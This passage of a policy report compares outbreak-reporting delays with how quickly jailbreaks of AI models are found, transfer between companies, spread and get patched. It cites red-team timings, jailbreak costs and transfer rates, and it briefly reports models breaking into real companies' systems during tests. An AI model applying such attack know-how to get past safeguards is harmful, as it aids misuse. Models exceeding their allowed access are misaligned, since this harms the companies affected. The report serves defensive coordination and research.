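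In *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*, Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015) offer an indirect test of whether governments delay news of the most alarming diseases. They compared the dates on which official and informal sources reported the same 111 outbreaks from the second half of 2012. If governments do delay such news, official sources should be further behind on those diseases. They found no significant difference. On a five-point severity scale, outbreaks that informal sources reported first averaged 3.68, and those that officials reported first averaged 3.58.

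Bahk and colleagues suggest that this reflects transparency, which is too generous because their search started from official reports and so could not include an outbreak that a government never admitted. A frightening disease may also make health workers hurry to report it but ministers hesitate to announce it, so the effects of severity could cancel out. Fear of restrictions probably delays some reports, but the effect can't be measured from these data.

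The IHR is meant to protect countries that report outbreaks. Other countries may go beyond the WHO's recommendations, but their measures must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. A country whose measures interfere significantly with travel or trade must generally explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider, but can't force it to. Some countries wanted to tighten these rules during the recent negotiations, but the main change was that the head of the WHO may now help countries settle disagreements over them.

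The limits on what the WHO may pass on also protect a country that reports honestly. They give it some time before its neighbours react, but the neighbours have that much less time to prepare.

### Press, internet and informal networks

In the example above, the government's decision depends on the chance of exposure. Outsiders can raise that chance, and under the IHR their reports can lead to a question that the government has to answer when it could otherwise have said nothing. The WHO may act on reports from the media and other unofficial sources, but must first ask the country concerned to verify them. The country has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever information it has.

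In 2018, about a quarter of events in the WHO's African Region came to light when the WHO's regional office noticed them while monitoring the media, according to Impouma and colleagues. The countries then verified and reported them. Some of those countries would presumably have reported within a few days anyway. Still, this is the most direct evidence that outside information leads to official reports, because it tracks individual events from detection to official report.

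However, outside networks can publish only what someone tells them. ProMED-mail reported SARS on 10 February 2003, only one day before the WHO and about three months after the outbreak began.

By 2012, official and informal sources usually reported outbreaks at about the same time. Bahk and colleagues found that informal sources were first in 70% of the outbreaks they studied, but the median official delay was only 1.26 days. In 61% of cases, the first official and informal reports contained the same information. When the official report contained more, it typically came almost a week later, so some of the delay came from preparing a fuller account. Informal sources also missed 59 of the 170 new outbreaks that officials reported.

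Bahk and colleagues compare their result with earlier estimates of 16, 10 and 4 days and conclude that official sources have been catching up. Part of this trend comes from the studies using different official sources. The 16-day and 4-day estimates are for the WHO's own notices, whereas Bahk and colleagues counted any government website, Facebook page or Twitter account. A health ministry can post on Twitter long before the WHO publishes anything.

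A free press and widespread internet access should make informal reports more likely. McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, tested this with 318 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. They measured the time from the first record of an outbreak to the first public report by anyone, and estimated how the daily chance of a report varied with national conditions. Reports came faster in countries with a freer press and more internet users. The expected lag was more than a month in a country with nobody online (a daily chance of roughly 3%) and one day in a country where 75 people in 100 were online (roughly 50%).

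The direction of the internet effect is believable, but its size is doubtful. Internet use grew in the same years in which reporting improved for other reasons, and the model had no separate term for the year. Some of the improvement attributed to the internet may therefore have come from SARS or better laboratories. The model also linked higher health spending and more mobile phones with slightly longer lags. McAlarnen and colleagues attribute this largely to where particular outbreaks happened, such as West Nile virus in the United States. The locations of outbreaks could also have distorted the internet result.

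### Why one study seems to blame civil liberties

Tsai and colleagues appear to contradict all this, because they found a longer "timeliness gap" in countries with greater civil liberties. The gap averaged 6.3 days in free countries and 3.2 days in unfree ones. After they adjusted for other factors, the odds of a gap longer than three days were 10.6 times as high in free countries, although the confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 65. At one point their paper calls the longer gap a longer delay in reporting, which is misleading.

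The gap is ProMED-mail's lead over the WHO, so it doesn't include the time between the start of an outbreak and the first report. Suppose a local newspaper in a country with a free press learns of an outbreak, ProMED-mail reports it on day 3, and the WHO publishes its notice on day 9. The gap is six days. Now suppose that in a country that censors its press, ProMED-mail doesn't learn of an outbreak until day 20, and the WHO follows on day 21. The gap is only one day, even though both reports came later.

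| | First public report | WHO's notice | Lag as McAlarnen and colleagues would measure it | Gap as Tsai and colleagues would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free press | Day 3 | Day 9 | 3 days | 6 days |
| Censored press | Day 20 | Day 21 | 20 days | 1 day |

The free country has the longer gap even though the world hears about its outbreak 17 days sooner, so both studies can be right. Tsai and colleagues expected their result for much the same reason, and they warn that a shorter gap may mean nothing for public health in a country that suppresses information. They also suggest that official procedures in developed countries are slow. That may be true, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether the WHO was slow to post its notice or a newspaper reported the outbreak early.

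Press freedom also differs from democracy in general. Kluberg and colleagues divided outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was. The lags grew longer from the most democratic group to the third, then shorter in the least democratic group. An authoritarian government can run an efficient disease surveillance system but may not announce what it finds.

### Which of these apply to AI companies?

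Most of these influences have a plausible counterpart in AI. The main exception is national internet use, and outside reporting works for only some findings.

| Driver | Evidence from outbreaks | Plausible counterpart among AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deadline | Weak for the IHR, since much of the improvement came before it applied | Yes, if a government sets one |
| Ability to confirm a finding | Convincing cases, but few measurements | Yes: staff and computing power to reproduce a jailbreak |
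| Number of cases needed to declare an outbreak | Fairly good for detection | Yes: a company's rule for when to investigate |
| Losses after an honest report | Clear logic and some cases, but no good estimate of the effect | Yes: lost customers or government restrictions |
| Outsiders who publish first | Fairly good | For jailbreaks, yes, because outsiders can find them. For misuse findings, mostly no, because the evidence is in private company records |
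| A central body that can demand a reply | Good: about a quarter of African events in 2018 followed media monitoring | Yes, if a central body has that power |
| Share of the population online | An association of doubtful size | No: AI companies and their users are already online |

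## How quickly are jailbreaks found, spread and fixed?

Experts can find a universal jailbreak for many leading AI models within a working day, and anyone who has one can try it on another company's model within minutes. Researchers have trained a filter to block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing a single example. There is much less evidence on how soon other people copy a jailbreak, how soon a banned user turns up elsewhere, or how many days a developer needs to fix a live product.

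The AI data also differ in kind from the outbreak data. Epidemiologists could date hundreds of real events, but most of the AI figures come from testers who timed themselves, counted their costs or measured success rates. These figures are therefore better evidence of how fast things could happen than of how fast they actually happen.

### Finding a jailbreak

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute needed 10 minutes of expert time to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier system, but more than 7 hours on the later one. It expects a novice would take far longer.

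The institute presents the difference as progress in safeguards, and much of it probably is. But its testers broke the earlier system with a method that was already public, and had to develop a new one for the later system. The comparison therefore also gives a rough idea of how much time a leaked jailbreak saves attackers, who may be able to repeat in minutes what took an expert most of a day.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) breaks down more of the institute's results by topic and company. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for a newer model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Anthropic's testers generally took longer. Cunningham and colleagues invited people to break several generations of the classifiers that protect Claude models, and recorded how long the successful testers took.

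| Target | Topic | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a public method |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| A single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | Biological misuse | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
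| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| Claude with Anthropic's older classifiers | Weapons of mass destruction | 27 hours on average, for four jailbreaks |
| Claude with a classifier that checks whole exchanges | Weapons of mass destruction | 100 hours, for one jailbreak |
| Claude with the two-stage system of January 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction | None found in 1,736 hours |

Anthropic's times for finding jailbreaks leave out the hours spent by people who tried and failed. On the January 2026 system, one tester needed 30 hours to find a serious but not universal jailbreak, which got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. At that rate, 100 people each spending ten hours a week attacking a similar system would find about one such flaw every 12 days. This estimate rests on a single success, so the true rate could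 easily be several times higher or lower.

FAR.AI's July 2026 test measured the cost of jailbreaking models instead of the time it took. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreaks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. For the test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and assembled them into 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of harm.

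Of the random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok, at an average cost of about $58 per jailbreak, and 18 were universal on Gemini, at about $278. Of the tester's 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An attacker with similar tools can run queries like these in parallel, so a search on either model presumably takes hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for the two models that withstood the testing, but they could still be vulnerable. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and when none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work could still be as high as 0.3%. The tester's 500 also failed, so the real share is probably much lower. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be particularly effective against strong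 defences.

According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running 10,000 chips for roughly three days.

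An attacker who needs only one answer can succeed much faster. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, which takes minutes. A model can fail that test and still resist every universal jailbreak FAR.AI tried.

The newest models are harder to jailbreak, at least in their developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that on its set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures seem to cover only the models' own refusals, not the classifiers around them, which may be why Sol did so much better in FAR.AI's testing. They also don't measure how many hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak. Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, because the institute's team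 has found more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

### Do jailbreaks work on other companies' models?

Transfer rates in recent papers range from about 20% to more than 95%. Much of the variation seems to depend on whether the attack starts on a weak model or a strong one.

An attacker can develop a jailbreak on a small open model using a private computer, where no developer will notice. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tried them on other models without adjusting them to each target. About 21% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rates were much higher on several open models. A guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* also described jailbreaks that went straight from small open models to leading systems, but we can't judge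 from an anecdote how often that happens.

A 21% success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try several attacks. With ten attacks that each had an independent 21% chance of working, at least one would work about 90% of the time. Attacks built by the same method probably tend to fail together, so the real chance is lower, but the attacker loses little by trying all ten unless the developer notices and closes the account.

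Attacks that start on a strong model transfer much better. *ICON* (2026) found that prompts which had worked on Claude 4.5 also worked, unchanged, 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% of the time on Llama-4. Prompts that had worked on GPT-4o were less successful on Qwen-max, at 67.9%.

*It's a TRAP!* (2025) found a similar pattern for a related kind of attack, in which someone plants instructions that hijack an AI agent as it browses the web. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, whereas many attacks that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest one. *SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, found several jailbreaks that succeeded more often on a second model than on the one they were made for.

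The high rates should be discounted somewhat, because *ICON* and *It's a TRAP!* counted only attacks that had already succeeded on the first model, and all the target models named here date from 2025 or earlier. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer also depends on how similarly the two models represent text internally. An attacker can increase that similarity on purpose, so a determined attacker may achieve higher rates than those for jailbreaks that transfer by accident.

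If Alder's safeguards are stronger than Birch's, a jailbreak that beats Alder will probably beat Birch as well, while Birch's jailbreaks may be of little interest to Alder. A warning from Alder therefore seems very valuable, but less so if Birch's model has many other weaknesses. Grok 4.5, for example, had hundreds of working jailbreaks in July, and blocking one of them would hardly have inconvenienced an attacker. A single warning probably helps most when both companies have strong safeguards and few working jailbreaks remain. The published transfer rates are least informative about such pairs.

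### How long do public jailbreaks last?

People share and improve jailbreaks in research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Timm and colleagues took ideas from all of these but usually rewrote them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular prompts. These versions still jailbroke two flagship models. A published prompt may therefore stop working fairly soon, while the idea behind it remains useful for much longer.

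Some developers don't block even the exact wording of a public jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI test, found that one written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model, which suggests that it stayed useful for months.

Neither case shows how soon a second person uses a jailbreak after the first one posts it. Copying a prompt takes minutes, so the delay depends on how quickly people with harmful aims hear about it, which tests of models can't measure. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had publicly broken some new defences within hours of release. This evidence is now old, and it concerns enthusiasts, who may attack a new defence much faster than criminals adopt the resulting jailbreaks.

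### People who use several services

The people in OpenAI's 2025 cases who already used several models needed no time to move from one company's service to another. Others may move only after a company stops them, and the cases don't show how many days the move takes. The one day in the Alder and Birch example is plausible but only an assumption. Opening an account is quick, but a user may first have to find a new identity or payment method.

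FAR.AI found that a universal jailbreak for Grok cost less than one two-hundredth of the lowest estimate for the models that withstood its attacks. This gives people a good reason to try a model with weaker safeguards when one with stronger safeguards refuses their request, but FAR.AI did not track whether users do this. The incentive also varies, since someone who wants a simple phishing email can use almost any model, while someone who needs the best available hacking ability may keep attacking the model that has it.

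### Fixing a jailbreak

The most useful research on quick fixes is still the 2024 work by Peng and colleagues. They asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only one or a few examples. Their best method had four steps:

- Start from one successful jailbreak of each type.
- Have a language model write about 1,000 similar ones, aimed at a range of harmful requests.
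- Retrain the filter that checks users' inputs on these examples, together with harmless requests.
- Set the filter's threshold so that it doesn't refuse more harmless requests than before.

They tested this on three models with six types of jailbreak. With one example of each type, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants new to the filter. Much of the drop came from the invented examples. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average after the update, compared with about 1.3% with all of them.

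Suppose a jailbreak works on half of all attempts. After a 240-fold reduction, an attacker needs about 480 attempts for each success instead of 2. If a new variant cuts the reduction to 15-fold, the attacker needs about 30. A patient person can make 30 attempts, although each one gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

The result is encouraging for sharing because the example doesn't have to come from the developer's own users. If Alder sends Birch one working prompt, Birch can generate the variants itself, which would be harder to do from a description alone. The method matters too, because the text-pattern filters that Peng and colleagues also tried worked well against attacks like the example but lost much more of their effect against variants.

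Fixes will probably work less well in practice than in the study. It used models that are now old, and its variants came from researchers who were not trying to defeat the updated filter. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterward, and it did not count the time detection takes. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid fixing isn't enough when a single answer could cause great harm. It works better when an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, because the developer has time to intervene.

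The filter wrongly blocked few requests in their tests, but they trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection of chatbot conversations, which they acknowledge probably helped. Cunningham and colleagues got better figures by running their January 2026 system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month to see what it would have refused. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the share wrongly blocked would be lower.

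A hurried fix could give up some of that improvement. A developer that returned to the old rate for a week would refuse 3,300 more requests in every million, which might be acceptable for a serious jailbreak but not as a permanent policy. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter designed to avoid this trade-off. The filter trains continually against an attacking system that disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it can't succeed by blocking everything that looks strange.

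None of this research measures how long it takes to go from a report to a working fix on a live service. Retraining a small filter on a few thousand examples should take hours at most, so testing and deployment probably account for most of the delay. Dated incidents such as the Fable 5 jailbreak are better evidence of how long those steps take than laboratory studies. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, but outsiders can have difficulty testing the fix. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and the UK institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

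A fix may also leave many other jailbreaks working. In the FAR.AI study, the tester's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Strong safeguards take much longer to build than to update. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year improving the layers of protection around the models that withstood FAR.AI's test. A company without such layers has no classifier to retrain overnight, so a quick warning may not help it much until it builds one.

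Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who runs a copy can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, so they hardly need a jailbreak. But a deployer that hosts an open model for customers can add its own filter, so it could act on a warning that the original developer can't.

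## How fast is fast enough?

A warning to another developer helps only if that developer fixes the flaw sooner because of it, while there is still harm to prevent. A ten-day delay can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on what happens in those ten days. Epidemiologists judge a reporting delay by comparing it with the time one case takes to cause the next. A simple model allows the same kind of comparison for AI misuse, although nobody has measured most of its inputs.

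### Delay compared with the speed of a disease

*Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control* (Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much transmission had already happened by the time a Dutch health authority heard about a case. For all six diseases studied, the reported patient had already caused more than 80% of the infections that patient would ever cause, so isolating the patient achieved little. But the authority could still trace the people the patient had infected and stop them from infecting others, so the more useful figure is the share of infections caused by those people that had already happened.

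| Disease | Median reporting delay | Median time from one case to the next | Share of contacts' infections that had already happened | Relative cut in that share from reporting one day sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | 8.6 days | 27.5 days | 15% | 9.7% |
| Measles | 9.0 days | 11.6 days | 42% | 12.6% |
| Hepatitis B | 14.7 days | 47.5 days | 46% | 1.5% |
| Shigellosis | 14.6 days | 5 days | 84% | 2.4% |

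Hepatitis A and measles cases take about the same time to report, but measles reports come much later in the outbreak because measles passes from person to person more than twice as fast.

An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case. In these calculations, a measles patient infects eight people if nobody intervenes, so the authority has to prevent more than seven-eighths of the infections. That would require measles reports to arrive within a median of 5 days of the first symptoms, or 2 days under a stricter version of the test. Hepatitis A reports could take 17 days, or 8 under the stricter version. The real limits are shorter, since the researchers assumed that all transmission stops the moment a report arrives.

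A small improvement to a very slow system can be nearly useless. Researchers concluded, for example, that faster reporting of shigellosis would not be worth the money for outbreak control. Reports arrive so late that getting them one day sooner would make almost no difference, and only a median delay of 3 days or less would be enough.

Speed also can't make up for missing reports. If more than about 30% of cases go unreported, the authority can't control any of the six diseases this way, even when every other report arrives on the day symptoms start. For measles, the limit is 12%.

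Whether an outbreak can be stopped also depends on how much the disease spreads before anyone can notice it. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) measures this as the share of infections that patients cause before they have symptoms. If each patient infects three people on average, isolating the sick can stop the outbreak only when that share is below one third. The paper estimates the share at 30% to 50% for pandemic flu but at most 11% for SARS, because SARS patients became most infectious some days after falling ill. Any delay in isolating patients has the same effect as a larger share. For a jailbreak, the equivalent is the misuse that happens before any developer detects it, which no warning can prevent.

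### Do delays do as much damage as models predict?

Some field data fit the theory well. In Haiti, response teams visited cholera patients' homes and neighbourhoods to treat water, hand out soap and sometimes give antibiotics. *Estimating effectiveness of case-area targeted response interventions against cholera in Haiti* (Michel, Gaudart and colleagues, 2019) compared 238 local outbreaks by how soon a team first arrived. The study counted cases from the fourth day onward and adjusted for differences such as population density. Compared with outbreaks where the team took more than a week to arrive, outbreaks had 50% fewer cases when it came after 3 to 7 days, 68% fewer after 2 days and 76% fewer within a day.

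The true effect may be smaller. An outbreak that dies out in three days is unlikely to get its first visit after a week, so the slow group probably contains too many long outbreaks.

For COVID-19 the evidence is less consistent. *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2020) modelled the effect of delays in testing patients. If tracing took no time, testing on the day symptoms began could prevent up to 80% of onward infections. A three-day wait reduced this to 42%, and a seven-day wait to 5%.

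A few months later, England accidentally ran a similar experiment. In September 2020, 15,861 positive results failed to reach the national contact tracing system on time, and tracing took about three days longer than usual. An early modelling study estimated that this caused more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the affected patients' contacts and found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, but more infection outside households. Among people from other households who met a patient's infected contact, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group.

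The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The modelling study used regional totals, which include people nobody traced but are also affected by anything else that raised a region's cases. Findlater and colleagues followed individuals, but only those patients had named, and deaths were too rare in their data to reveal a moderate effect. The real damage was probably well below the first estimate but above zero.

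A three-day delay might do so little because the patients still got their own results on time and could tell the people they had met. A delay in one channel matters less when people get the news through another. Likewise, a warning from Alder would add little if the jailbreak were already on a forum that Birch's staff read.

Models may generally overstate the benefit of reducing delays. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of COVID-19 measures, covers 12 modelling studies that found a modest benefit from contact tracing and one natural experiment that did not. According to *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, Uganda detected and reported outbreaks faster than the African region as a whole in 2018, yet its outbreaks lasted longer. The two datasets may define the end of an outbreak differently,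 however. The percentages in the next model warrant the same caution.

### A model of one warning

This model is illustrative and does not estimate real misuse. Misuse of a jailbreak begins on a peer's platform on day 0. Without a warning, the peer notices on day 14 and needs two days to build a fix, so misuse ends on day 16. With a warning on day 5, the same two-day fix ends it on day 7. If the sender's lawyers review the warning for five more days, it arrives on day 10 and misuse ends on day 12.

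Suppose first that use of the jailbreak doubles every *d* days as it spreads. Total misuse by day *T* is then proportional to 2^(*T*/*d*) − 1. The example uses a *d* of 3 days. A formula from Fraser and colleagues gives about that doubling time if each user passes the jailbreak on to two others after an average of 4.3 days. If misuse starts at one successful harmful request a day, the total reaches about 170 by day 16.

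Now suppose the jailbreak doesn't spread, but there is the same small chance every day that somebody uses it for one grave act. Doubling the number of days then roughly doubles the risk. The table uses a daily chance of 1 in 1,000.

| | No warning, fix on day 16 | Warning on day 5, fix on day 7 | Warning on day 10, fix on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading use: harmful requests | 170 | 17 (90% avoided) | 65 (62% avoided) |
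| One grave act: total chance | 1.6% | 0.7% (56% avoided) | 1.2% (25% avoided) |

The late warning lets through almost four times as many harmful requests as the early warning, though it still avoids 62% of the misuse. In the grave-act case, the delay from legal review removes more than half of the warning's value.

In both cases, the value of a warning depends on the head start it gives, which is the time between the warning and the day the peer would have noticed by itself. The early warning gives nine days and the late one gives four. When misuse is spreading, a head start of one doubling time prevents roughly half of it, two prevent three-quarters, and three prevent seven-eighths. For a grave act, each day of head start removes the same amount of risk, here one-sixteenth of the total.

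Changing the doubling time gives a slightly odd result.

| Doubling time | Misuse avoided by a fix on day 7 | Misuse avoided by a fix on day 12 | Harmful requests before a fix on day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.8% | 94% | 183 |
| 3 days | 90% | 62% | 17 |
| 7 days | 74% | 41% | 10 |
| 14 days | 66% | 33% | 8 |
| No growth | 56% | 25% | 7 |

A warning avoids a larger share of misuse when misuse grows faster, because most of it would have come in the last few days before day 16. But faster growth still leaves the peer worse off. With a one-day doubling time, it suffers more misuse by day 7 than it would by day 16 with a three-day doubling time. A company that reported only the percentage of misuse avoided could therefore look most successful when its peer had suffered the most misuse.

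Real misuse can't double forever, because a limited number of people want to do harm with a given AI model. Once most of them have the jailbreak, growth slows and the results move toward the bottom row. Late warnings are then worth less than the model's estimates for fast-growing misuse.

The same calculation works for the earlier Alder and Birch example. The banned user reached Birch on 13 March, and Birch had its fix 11 days later, on 24 March. If Birch would otherwise have taken 16 days, Alder's warning avoided about 70% of the misuse, assuming misuse doubled every three days, and 31% of the risk of a grave act. If Alder had called on 11 March, Birch would have had its fix two days after the user arrived, avoiding about 99% of the misuse and 88% of the risk.

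### When a warning is worth little

If the peer would have noticed on day 6 anyway, a warning on day 5 prevents only about 24% of misuse that spreads and 13% of the risk of a grave act. The five-day legal review would make the warning worthless. Sharing therefore helps least between companies that monitor the same forums and catch the same users at about the same time.

A peer that can't fix the flaw gains nothing from the warning, except perhaps a reason to watch certain accounts or withdraw the model. The warning still helps a peer that is slow to fix it. If the peer needs ten days instead of two, misuse of its model ends on day 15 with the early warning and on day 24 without it. That nine-day head start still avoids about 88% of spreading misuse. But about 134 harmful requests get through, compared with 17 for a two-day fix, and only faster repair can reduce that number.

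Sometimes the jailbreak doesn't work on the peer's model. If only one in five transfers, the average benefit of a warning falls to a fifth of the figures above. That is a weak argument against sending warnings, because the recipient can often find out whether a jailbreak works within minutes by trying the prompt. The argument becomes strong if each warning takes days of staff time to prepare.

The hardest thing to find is the date on which the peer would have acted alone. Phishing offers a rare measurement. Banks hire takedown companies to remove websites that imitate them, and these companies did not share their lists of such sites with each other. The security researcher Tyler Moore and his colleagues obtained lists from two of them and could see when one company knew about a site that its rival was responsible for removing. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the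 bad guys take over personal computers*, the responsible company was unaware of more than a third of the pages, although it could typically remove a page within 24 hours of learning about it.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* reports that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never heard about them, and about two days longer when it found out late. Using what they call a "rough and ready" model, the researchers estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

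Even the sites the responsible company never knew about eventually came down, probably because somebody complained to the internet provider. A warning therefore prevented only about five days of a site's potential harm. AI developers could make a similar comparison by keeping dated lists of the jailbreaks and accounts they find and letting an outsider match them.

### Where the comparison with outbreaks fails

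Thompson, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that pathogens also evolve, and that treatments can favour the variants that escape them. But mutations are random, whereas an attacker can read a refusal, guess what triggered the filter and rewrite the prompt the same afternoon.

Computer worms are a closer comparison in this respect, because people write them. In 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways of stopping a worm like it in *Internet Quarantine*. If defenders shared the addresses of infected computers, they had to block each one within 20 minutes to limit the worm to 1% of vulnerable computers. If they shared a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm, they had two hours, because one signature stops every copy.

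A list of banned accounts is like the list of addresses, and a jailbreak prompt is like the signature. Sharing the prompt should therefore give a peer lab more time than sharing the list, since it also protects against users nobody has identified yet. The advantage shrinks if attackers keep changing the prompt. If a worm changed its form with every copy, defenders would need a new signature for each infected machine, and signatures would work no better than addresses.

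The simulations also show that a small gap in coverage can let a worm reach many machines. When the 100 largest internet providers all took part, they covered 99.7% of the routes between vulnerable networks. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted. A banned user can exploit a gap even more easily than a worm can, because the user can deliberately look for a developer that receives no warnings.

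A fix is also less durable than immunity to a disease like measles. The model assumes that a fix ends misuse completely, but the laboratory fixes described earlier cut the success of new variants about 15-fold. If attempts keep doubling every three days, misuse returns to its old level about 12 days after such a fix. After a 240-fold cut, the best result for attacks of a known type, it returns in about 24 days. These periods are probably underestimates, because attempts would grow more slowly once the jailbreak stopped working well, but the peer may still need several rounds of warnings. It may also lose the fix when it releases a new AI model.

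A warning that contains a working jailbreak can spread the misuse if it leaks, unlike a warning about a virus. Suppose the early warning leaks on the day it arrives, and misuse runs at ten times its usual rate until the fix. A peer that needs two days to fix its model sees about 90 harmful requests, compared with 170 without a warning. A peer that needs ten days sees about 1,260, compared with 1,100 without a warning. The risk of a leak is therefore a reason to be careful about sending full prompts to companies that are slow to fix their models, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from companies that can do so quickly.

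A developer's response can make things worse for its peers, which rarely happens when a hospital isolates a patient. In the Alder and Birch example, the user went to Birch because Alder had banned the account. Alder knew in advance when the ban would happen, so it could have warned Birch first.

The largest difference is that one user can do enormous harm. Thompson and colleagues list several meanings of "under control", including no transmission in an area, each case causing fewer than one new case, and severe cases staying below a set number. The last is a reasonable goal for phishing emails. But a jailbreak that gives help with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe even if it never spreads beyond its first user, so declining use is not enough. A fix also can't take back an answer the user has already saved. After that, only a misuse finding that helps somebody locate the user can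 prevent the harm.

The two cases in the model can also be stages of one incident. A few infected people often cause most of the new infections in an outbreak, and one person who posts a jailbreak on a busy forum could similarly cause most of its spread. Until someone posts it, there may be almost no misuse and only a small chance each day that a post will appear. Two laboratory releases of smallpox in Birmingham show how much the early stage can matter. In 1966 nobody recognised the disease until around the 45th case, when an epidemic was well under way. In 1978 doctors isolated the first patient and the one person that patient had infected, and the disease went no further, according to *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*.

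### Hours, days or weeks

A delay of hours matters if misuse doubles within hours, as it might when automated agents pass a method to each other. If misuse doubles every six hours, fixing the jailbreak on day 8 instead of day 7 multiplies total misuse by 16, unless attackers have run out of uses for it. If misuse doubles every three days, the same delay increases the total by about a third, and if it doubles every three weeks, by about a sixth.

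Hours can also matter for a grave act, even though each hour saved removes only a small share of the risk. If the act would do $1 billion of damage and has a daily chance of 1 in 1,000, each day of delay costs $1 million on average, or about $42,000 an hour. Few legal reviews are worth that much. If the daily chance is 1 in a million, a day of delay costs $1,000 on average, and the review may well be worth it. Nobody can estimate such chances accurately, but a company can usually tell a jailbreak that helps with weapons of mass destruction from one that produces offensive poems.

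When a jailbreak spreads between people over several days, delaying a warning by a few hours makes little difference, but delaying it by a working week makes a large one. This is probably the most common serious case, although the three-day doubling time is only an assumption. A company could reasonably wait until the next morning to send the warning, but not until a meeting the following week.

A warning that comes weeks late is still useful if the peer would not have found the flaw for months. If misuse runs at a steady rate and the peer would have fixed the flaw on day 92, a warning on day 30 followed by a two-day fix prevents about 65% of the misuse. Old flaws can also harm new victims. In the phishing research, about 60% of sites online after a month were still receiving fresh spam advertising, according to Threatpost, so removing even those sites would have protected people.

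## How long did sharing take in the incidents of 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By the evening of 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, Anthropic had read a report on the method, and a US government order had led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone. Fable 5 came back 19 days later. The people involved shared the finding within days, but then spent more than two weeks settling how serious it was and getting a fix built and approved.

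Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, took much longer to report a different kind of problem. Models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during its tests in May, and Irregular told the developers in late July.

### Fable 5, from release to return

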